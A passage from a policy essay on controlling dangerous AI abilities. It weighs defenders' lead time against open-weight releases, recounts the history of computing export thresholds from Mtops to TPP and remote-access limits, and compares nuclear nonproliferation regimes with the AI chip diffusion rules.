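Her argument concerns fixed abilities, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which get cheaper to reproduce every year. It doesn't apply to controls on whatever systems are currently the most capable. She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each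 year.

The length of the buffer is

buffer = date of wide availability − date when experts can foresee the ability.

Developers can give defenders more time by delaying open release, which Toner supports, and by testing for dangerous abilities early. If a forecast comes three months before the first model with a dangerous ability, and open-weight models with that ability follow five months after that model, defenders have eight months. Toner's plan works only if they can finish preparing in that time.

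In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) sort those preparations into three kinds. They expect limits on a model's abilities or availability to become less feasible as more developers can build it, so they look for measures at later points on the path from use to harm. A society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it once someone attempts it, or remedy the damage, and an official can check which of these is missing. For an attack on a hospital's computers, avoidance might mean prosecuting the gangs that carry out such attacks, defence might mean repairing the software, and remedy might mean keeping backups so that doctors can go on treating patients.

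### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years before its maintainers repaired it. But the model could find flaws much faster than people could fix them, and Anthropic said at the launch that more than 99% were still unrepaired.

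Open-weight models trail the leaders in hacking by about four to seven months, so the buffer before one matches Mythos Preview would end between August and November 2026. Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. Raschka, using a different measure, estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the closed models of early September. An open-weight model has therefore probably come close to Mythos Preview within eight months, but neither estimate is a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, so they don't establish a match in hacking.

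Repairs also have to reach users. GLM-5.3 has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on people who hadn't installed them, so a repair can help attackers target anyone who updates slowly. The buffer is probably long enough for a browser that updates itself, but this is much less likely for a hospital that runs old equipment.

The June order shows how a restriction can waste defenders' lead time. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, defenders lost access too, while Chinese developers kept working. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. One leaderboard isn't enough to establish that K3 was stronger overall, but anyone keeping a model from defenders abroad has to expect that attackers will soon have something similar.

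OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra by function when it began releasing the model in September 2026. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers could use the full cyber functions. This lets most customers use everything else, but it relies on the refusals holding up, and the Fable 5 episode began with a way around such safeguards. The same lag of four to seven months would end Astra's buffer between January and April 2027. The share of vulnerable systems with repairs installed by then would be much better evidence of whether the time was well used than the number of flaws the testers find.

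### Resilience and biological harm

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to focus mainly on *resilience*, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and to avoid what they call extraordinary intervention. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by three features: it acts on harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The June order to Anthropic arguably had all three features.

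Critics of restrictions object mainly that they depend on a single barrier. If a technical advance makes models much cheaper to train, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it has no other defense ready. Critics also expect restrictions to escalate, because a government that wants to keep an ability scarce will have to license models, then restrict open weights, then perhaps control what researchers may publish or where they may travel. Resilience, by contrast, works against an attack from any source, including one that uses no AI.

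Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. The precedent is encouraging but only partly applies, because those tools left most of the attack to people, whereas current models can carry out many steps of an attack on a company network themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change won't be smooth. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices also need help.

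It also gives a reason why governments have neglected this work. Many agencies have to cooperate and Congress has to fund it, while a minister or president can restrict a company with one signature. This is a practical weakness in the case for resilience, because a plan that needs competent action from hundreds of bodies may arrive too late even if it is better than a ban in principle. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that can give defenders time. Their position is close to Toner's on what to do in the first few months.

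The strongest reply is that biological defences take much longer to deploy than software repairs, which a company can send to millions of computers in a day. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and factories then needed many more months to supply the world. An open-weight model can arrive in less time than that. Far more people could also die if a biological defence failed, and a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack ends. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short and that fast progress could bring several new threats at once.

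Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can act on these other requirements now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. The disagreement depends largely on how much of the practical skill a model can supply. Governments have time to build resilience if it can supply little, but if it can guide a novice through the laboratory work, screening and vaccine preparations must be in place before the weights are public, because there will be no time afterwards.

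Different abilities therefore justify different delays, but each delay should depend on whether defenders have prepared, because a fixed period could end before they have. For hacking, a developer can give defenders a few months' start and then release the model more widely if repairs are reaching users. If a model substantially helps people make a contagious pathogen, the developer should withhold the weights until tests show that the defences work, even if other developers may later publish something similar.

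## Setting the threshold and keeping it current

Every control on computing needs a number to define which machines or models it covers. Computers improve so quickly that the number soon covers ordinary products or misses dangerous uses that have become easier. American officials have faced this problem since the 1980s, when they first had to define a supercomputer. Their controls were the earliest mixed regime in computing, since the government restricted the machines while scientists openly published many of the methods for using them.

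### The first supercomputer limits

Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed a licence. Personal computers made that policy impossible to enforce, because manufacturers around the world were producing millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a first group of models, including the IBM PC-XT. Japan had begun to make supercomputers, so in 1984 it and the United States agreed to jointly control the ten or so fastest models, which they listed by name.

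*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces how a single number replaced that list. In 1991 the two governments set a limit of 195 *Mtops* (millions of theoretical operations per second). Engineers calculate this rating from a computer's hardware, without running any program. Exporters of faster machines had to arrange safeguards, which could include 24-hour surveillance of the computer.

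The limit was soon too low. By early 1993 some workstations exceeded it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, which made them, an employee asked him to raise the limit. A year later the government raised it to 1,500 Mtops.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wrote their study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They wanted a way of choosing the next number that outsiders could check and officials could repeat. They argued that the controls made sense only if three things were true: some important military problems required very powerful computers, hostile countries had the skill to work on those problems, and governments could in fact control the computers. They turned these premises into a range for the threshold:

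1. Find the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control. This depends on its size, how many its makers sell, how many makers and dealers there are, and whether a buyer can expand a small version into a large one. The study assumed that governments lose control of a model two years after it goes on sale.
2. Find the most powerful computer that the target countries already have or can make. The higher of these two figures is the floor, *F*.
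3. List the military uses and the least powerful computer that can usefully perform each one. The researchers got these figures by asking the people who did the work.
4. Cross out every use below the floor, since controls can no longer prevent it. The lowest requirement left is the ceiling, *C*.

A workable threshold *T* then satisfies

*F* < *T* < *C*.

The control is no longer justified if no use remains above the floor. It also fails if the fastest computers on the market are barely faster than the uncontrollable ones, because hardly anything is left to control.

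For mid-1995 the study put the floor at about 4,200 Mtops and expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. It found a group of uses that began at around 7,000 Mtops, including acoustic sensor design and radar image processing. Military weather forecasting needed 10,000 or more. The threshold therefore had to be between about 4,200 and 7,000. Setting it near 4,200 would cover the most machines but be out of date within months, while setting it near 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up control over very few uses beyond those already lost.

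Governments could already no longer control the computing power needed for most of the roughly 600 research and testing uses in the study. A large number of these uses needed less than 1,000 Mtops, and Goodman and colleagues concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon either.

The gap may have been narrower than these figures suggest. Workstation makers often made 70–90% of a model's sales within two years, so governments could lose control of the model after only one year, which would raise the floor. The requirements came from American laboratories, and scientists with poor hardware sometimes find better algorithms, which would lower the ceiling.

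### Clusters of ordinary processors

*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for the new export limits that President Clinton announced in October 1995. For a group of countries that included Russia, China and India, computers above 7,000 Mtops now needed a licence for civilian buyers, and those above 2,000 Mtops needed one for military buyers. A 1998 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, repeats the argument that controls below 7,000 Mtops would become increasingly ineffective and burden the computer industry.

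The government then had to keep raising the limit. From 1995 the figures below are for civilian buyers in that group of countries.

| Announced or in force | Limit in Mtops |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years. Faster processors were one cause, but clusters weakened the method itself more, because officials rated individual computers and a buyer could link many machines that were each below the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. In 2003, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million and built the third-fastest system on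 the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers.

Goodman and colleagues warned in 1995 that the controls could collapse if the industry moved from powerful single machines to building blocks that could not be controlled. At the time, clusters still performed badly on problems whose parts must constantly exchange data, and they were too big for a ship or an aircraft. But researchers were already rewriting many programs to run on clusters, partly because they were cheaper.

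In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced Mtops with *adjusted peak performance*, which counts 64-bit operations per second and multiplies them by 0.9 for the vector processors of traditional supercomputers, but only 0.3 for ordinary processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a machine built from ordinary processors could perform 2.5 trillion before it needed a licence. The change reflected how common such machines had become, but a buyer could still purchase small computers separately and connect them.

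### Total processing performance and performance density

The American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, rate the chip instead of the whole computer. Their main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation.

NVIDIA's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is the same at either bit length.

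The 2022 rule covered chips that reached 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because training divides the work among thousands of chips. NVIDIA's A100 just met both conditions. NVIDIA responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but the same processing power for AI as the A100 and H100.

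The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, closed this gap by dropping the condition on links. It also introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could divide a powerful processor into several small ones that each fell below 4,800 and let the buyer connect them. The strictest controls started at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 5.92. Less strict controls started at 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

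NVIDIA then designed the H20 to fit under both bands.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | What kept it outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | Nothing |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | Link speed, until November 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Nothing |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Link speed, until November 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | TPP and density, until April 2025 |

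The H20 has 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but it reads its memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to generate each new piece of text. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training models but a very good one for running them, and TPP didn't show this. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

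Officials have since used memory bandwidth as a second measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) limited case-by-case review of sales to China to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gave NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so this time the limits were just above the specifications of an existing product.

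For AI, the floor should be the total computing power that a country can assemble from chips outside the regime's control. A single supercomputer was enough for most of the military uses in the 1995 study, but training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, so a country that makes a few good chips can still be short of computing power. The 1995 method, applied to single chips, would normally put the floor above the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the limit covered it and NVIDIA made a slower version for China. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500.

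Clusters may now be raising that total. Chinese companies, including ByteDance, found in early tests that large numbers of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500, a desktop chip that complies with the export rules, could pre-train small models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. They have reportedly ordered more than 10 million, and NVIDIA plans to make 6 million over one to two years. Under the 2023 definitions, a chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres can have a TPP of up to 4,800 whatever its density, and this per-chip limit doesn't restrict how many a customer buys. Six million chips just below that limit would have the same total TPP as about 1.8 million H100s. They would do much less useful work than those H100s because the chip's memory is small and slow, and the Chinese government may not allow bulk purchases.

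### Limits on the training run

Some laws instead apply the threshold to the model and count all the operations used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Laws in California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup>. Crossing any of these thresholds creates duties for the developer but doesn't prohibit the training.

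A chip's total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast it can compute, while a training threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model. A developer with few chips can therefore reach any threshold by running them for longer, though others may have released a better model by the time it finishes.

Training compute also corresponds only loosely to ability. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute, on Epoch AI's estimates, yet GPT-5 would be above the European threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it. Both would be below the threshold in California and New York. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than six for GPT-5 to fall below the European threshold too.

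Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object more broadly in *Mind the Gap* that these thresholds falsely treat the quantity of computing as a measure of what a model can do. They add that a small model built for one military task can outperform a general one at that task, and that almost no model had passed 10<sup>26</sup> when they wrote. They were criticising President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report models above that level. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters did recognise that specialised models could be dangerous at a smaller scale.

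The objection is convincing against using total training compute to decide that a model is safe. It is weaker against using the total to decide which developers must run tests, because officials can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The European law allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

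A training threshold also doesn't measure how many people later run the model. A developer that distils a larger model may stay well below the threshold, because the larger model's owner did most of the computing. Officials can check a chip's rating from its specifications, but for training they depend heavily on the developer's own figures.

### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies requires a licence when the chips involved total more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as keeping those companies from training or running advanced models on American technology.

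Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,800 gives about 760 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* arrives at the same number and calls it a very small cluster. At 16 bits, each chip performs up to about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that peak. The whole cluster then delivers

760 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second.

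Dividing the size of a training run by this rate gives its length.

| Training run | Operations | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Biological model at the 2023 reporting line | 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 months |
| European threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7 years |
| Californian and New York threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 11 years |

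The limit would therefore keep a Chinese company from using one rented cluster to train a model that competes with the leaders. A two-year run would produce a model of GPT-4's scale long after the leaders had moved on to better ones. But the company could still train small models and specialised biological ones, run experiments and fine-tune existing models. Training with 8-bit operations could also halve these times, because TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

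One existing contract far exceeds the limit. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary gained access to the chips in Norway. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 2,000 of them have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the limit. On the same assumptions, they could complete a run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over four months.

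A company might try to stay under the threshold by renting 760 H100s in each of several places. The rule adds together *linked data centers*, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads. Training one model across several sites requires that kind of connection, so splitting the cluster wouldn't help much with training. It would help more with running a finished model, because unlinked sites can serve separate customers. If each copy needs 30 chips, 760 chips can run 25 copies, and ten unlinked sites can run 250.

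The limit would still make large-scale use difficult. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of the computing China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Fitting that many chips under the limit would take almost 1,600 unlinked data centres. The limit would not protect against a single harmful act, which takes far fewer than 760 chips.

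### Keeping the number current

A fixed number is the easiest threshold for companies to follow, since they can plan products and contracts around it for years. It suits a limit that is meant to be temporary. Officials have to watch for the number becoming too low or too high. It has become too low when ordinary products cross it, as workstations did in 1993, and officials spend their time approving harmless sales. A fixed training threshold can become too high, because better algorithms let developers train dangerous models below it.

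Officials can correct the threshold through scheduled reviews. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year and thought that officials could update the floor quickly and cheaply from sales literature and market data. Military uses change more slowly and are harder to study. The researchers suggested that people who want looser controls should share the burden of showing that a use no longer needs a controlled computer.

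Governments have often promised regular threshold reviews and then held them late. The Commerce Department proposed annual reviews in 1990, but the limit stayed at 195 Mtops from 1991 to 1994. Goodman and colleagues observed that officials tended to wait for industry pressure to build. When the Commerce Department released their follow-up study, it called the work long-awaited.

AI chip companies can adapt between reviews. The A800 was on sale within about a month of the 2022 rule, and officials took a year to correct the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that updates would follow at least annually. Reviews are failing if companies respond to each new limit with a popular chip just below it. Officials can reduce this problem by testing a draft limit against the best chip an engineer could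 design to comply with it.

The third choice is to define the limit relative to the frontier, for example as a tenth of the computing used in the largest known training run. The American and Japanese list of the ten or so fastest supercomputers worked similarly. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and recommended indexing them. A relative limit keeps the number of covered machines or developers small, but officials need reliable information about the frontier, and companies need a published figure to plan around.

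A computing limit set relative to the leading developers works badly against a fixed dangerous ability, because the limit rises as those developers scale up while the computing needed for the ability falls. A model below the limit that passes a test for this ability is a sign that the limit has failed. Officials will notice this only if they also test models below the limit.

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is fixed and needs this kind of checking soon. If the computing required for a given ability falls sixfold in a year, a training run that took two years at the limit would take about four months. Lowering the limit would restore the delay, but each reduction would require licences for smaller and more ordinary customers. Eventually the limit would reach the floor, and officials would have to stop lowering it.

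## Bringing in other suppliers and buyers

A well-chosen threshold has little effect if buyers can get the same item from another country. A regime therefore needs the cooperation of other suppliers, who could undercut it, and of buyers, who could resell what they receive or find a seller outside the rules.

A supplier that joins gives up sales, and it gains security only if the other suppliers hold back too. A buyer compares what it gets inside the regime with what it could get outside. Let *V* be the value of legal supply to the buyer, *c* the cost of the conditions that come with it, *A* the value of what it could obtain by going round the rules, *p* the chance that the regime catches it, and *L* what it would then lose. The buyer does better by joining if

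*V* − *c* > *A* − *pL*.

A regime can offer better supply, ask for less in return, or punish evasion more. Governments usually start with the suppliers because a supplier that stays outside the regime raises *A* for every buyer.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea of an authority that would control uranium from the mine onwards. He added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

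Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months before working out the controls. In late December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

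Each government wanted the other to take the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreign officials while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch's plan also offered little to a state already well on the way to its own bomb.

### The exchange behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

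Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully and to let inspectors check that they did. The Soviet Union and Britain soon offered reactors as well, so an American refusal would have sent buyers to other suppliers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made this exchange a general rule. States that renounce nuclear weapons also accept IAEA inspection. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, the other parties promise to help them obtain it, and the nuclear-armed parties promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice and keep the skills it has gained. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving, and three years later it tested a bomb.

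The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament has caused the most resentment among states without the bomb. The treaty still binds its members after the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed, but such failures make it harder to add new conditions, because buyers who think the suppliers have broken their promise have little reason to accept more.

India's 1974 nuclear test exposed the main weakness in the exchange, because it used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's 1978 guidelines, members should sell listed items only to buyers who accept inspection and promise peaceful use, and should be especially cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992,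 after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods. It also began to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, instead of only those using the imported item.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each member issues its own export licences. In 2008 the group exempted India from the full inspection requirement at American urging, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, the group brought the United States and the Soviet Union together during the Cold War, because both had nuclear weapons and neither wanted more countries to get them. That common interest is missing when the main target of a control is a rival that could become a supplier itself.

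### Whether peaceful aid spread weapons

This kind of exchange can backfire if the technology that attracts buyers also helps them build what the regime forbids. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He concluded that even training scientists and supplying power reactors raised the risk. He argued that civilian aid makes a bomb cheaper to build and leaders more confident that they could build one, so they are more tempted to try in a crisis.

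In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig blames a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, or plants for making it. Nicholas Miller disputes the wider link in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. An energy programme adds technical capacity, but it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence agencies and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

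The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A signed agreement may lead to very little, and a country may have power reactors without much foreign help. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign civilian agreements as cover. Only ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, so the results can change depending on how a few cases are treated. The evidence against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants is much stronger than the evidence against selling reactors. A regime can follow the same principle by offering buyers the product but not the means of making it. For AI, that means selling chips or computing time to friendly buyers, but not the machines that make chips.

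### CoCom and Wassenaar

During the Cold War the Western allies coordinated their exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any one government could veto an exception for a sale to a communist country. The committee was not based on a treaty and relied on its members to enforce the rules at home. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress later banned the subsidiary's products from the American market for three years.

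CoCom closed in March 1994, after its members' common enemy had disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and includes Russia but not China. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each state decides for itself whether to license a sale. For more sensitive goods, a member that approves a sale another member refused within the past three years should report it to the others within 60 days, but they can't stop the sale.

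Changing the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. The arrangement is therefore of little use for controlling a fast-moving technology that some members want to keep from other members or those members' partners. The United States has instead pursued chip controls with a few allies.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, the United States could not block the sale of one machine to a Chinese customer because it contained too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. This account suits the article's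 argument that presidents already have enough leverage over allies.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. This gave American toolmakers a reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but didn't publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. The Netherlands followed in September with licences for the more advanced of the *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light than extreme ultraviolet machines. Neither country named China in its rules. The United States then extended its own list, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese ones, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

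Persuasion worked partly because the United States could also use legal force. American law applies to foreign-made goods in two main ways. One, as in the ASML case, is to require a licence if American content exceeds a set share of a product's value. The other is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on whether the maker used certain American technology, software or tools. When the United States applied that rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools.

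The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more rules of this type, including one for chipmaking equipment. The bureau exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other partners, which rewarded them for having their own controls. Three months earlier, the Dutch government had taken over licensing for two older DUV models that the United States had been controlling directly. Such allies can keep authority over their own companies by adopting roughly the rules that Washington wants.

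Dutch and Japanese controls do not fully match American ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that Dutch and Japanese companies may still service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while American companies may not. Chinese chipmakers also bought heavily before the rules tightened. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and that by one estimate they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

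### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also contained the control on weights, was the most ambitious attempt to organise the buyers of AI chips. It required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, then eased the requirement depending on the country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 countries in the top tier.

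| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Largely unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences within a national allocation |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Presumption of refusal |

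The basic allocation for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre operators could import chips outside that allocation if they met security conditions, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count towards it. A government could double its allocation by aligning its security and export rules with the American ones. Like the nuclear treaty, the rule offered buyers more supply in return for accepting conditions.

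Buyers focused mostly on the ceiling. The rule split the European Union's single market by putting ten members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2, and the European Commission objected. Poland, Israel and Switzerland resented being ranked below other friends of the United States. NVIDIA and other companies argued that the limits would reduce their sales and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 amid these protests, as Morrison Foerster recount, and said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries.

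Because the allocations never took effect, nobody can tell how many buyers would have accepted the conditions. Whether the warning about Chinese suppliers was right depended on how many chips China could spare for export. If Chinese factories could not meet demand at home, Tier 2 buyers had few alternatives in 2025, but they might have had more before the allocations were due to end in 2027. The diplomatic objection applied regardless of any forecast, because publicly ranking most countries as second-class makes it harder to get their help against smuggling.

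### Five new destinations and the United Arab Emirates

The rule of November 2026 covers fewer countries. Besides limiting remote access, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company that meets them can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

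Holland & Knight list the United Arab Emirates as a further new destination, with an exception for approved buyers, but the rule's own summary lists only the other five. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that an American rule of October 2023 had already extended chip restrictions to the Emirates. In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries for export purposes but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips.

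The July change shows what a cooperative buyer can get. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the bureau cited the two countries' military partnership and the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion as reasons for it. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive advanced chips in the Emirates without a licence. The Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same access for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval.

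Malaysia fared worse. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes this as making Malaysia in effect an extension of American export controls. Sixteen months later, Malaysia was among the five countries facing a licence requirement. Buyers have less reason to enforce American-style rules if they face such a requirement even after adopting them. However, American officials may have judged that the permits weren't stopping diversion, and a new permit system is little evidence of enforcement.

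The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats raise *L*, the buyer's loss if caught. They are most convincing to countries that depend on the American market and have no other source of good chips.

### The MATCH Act

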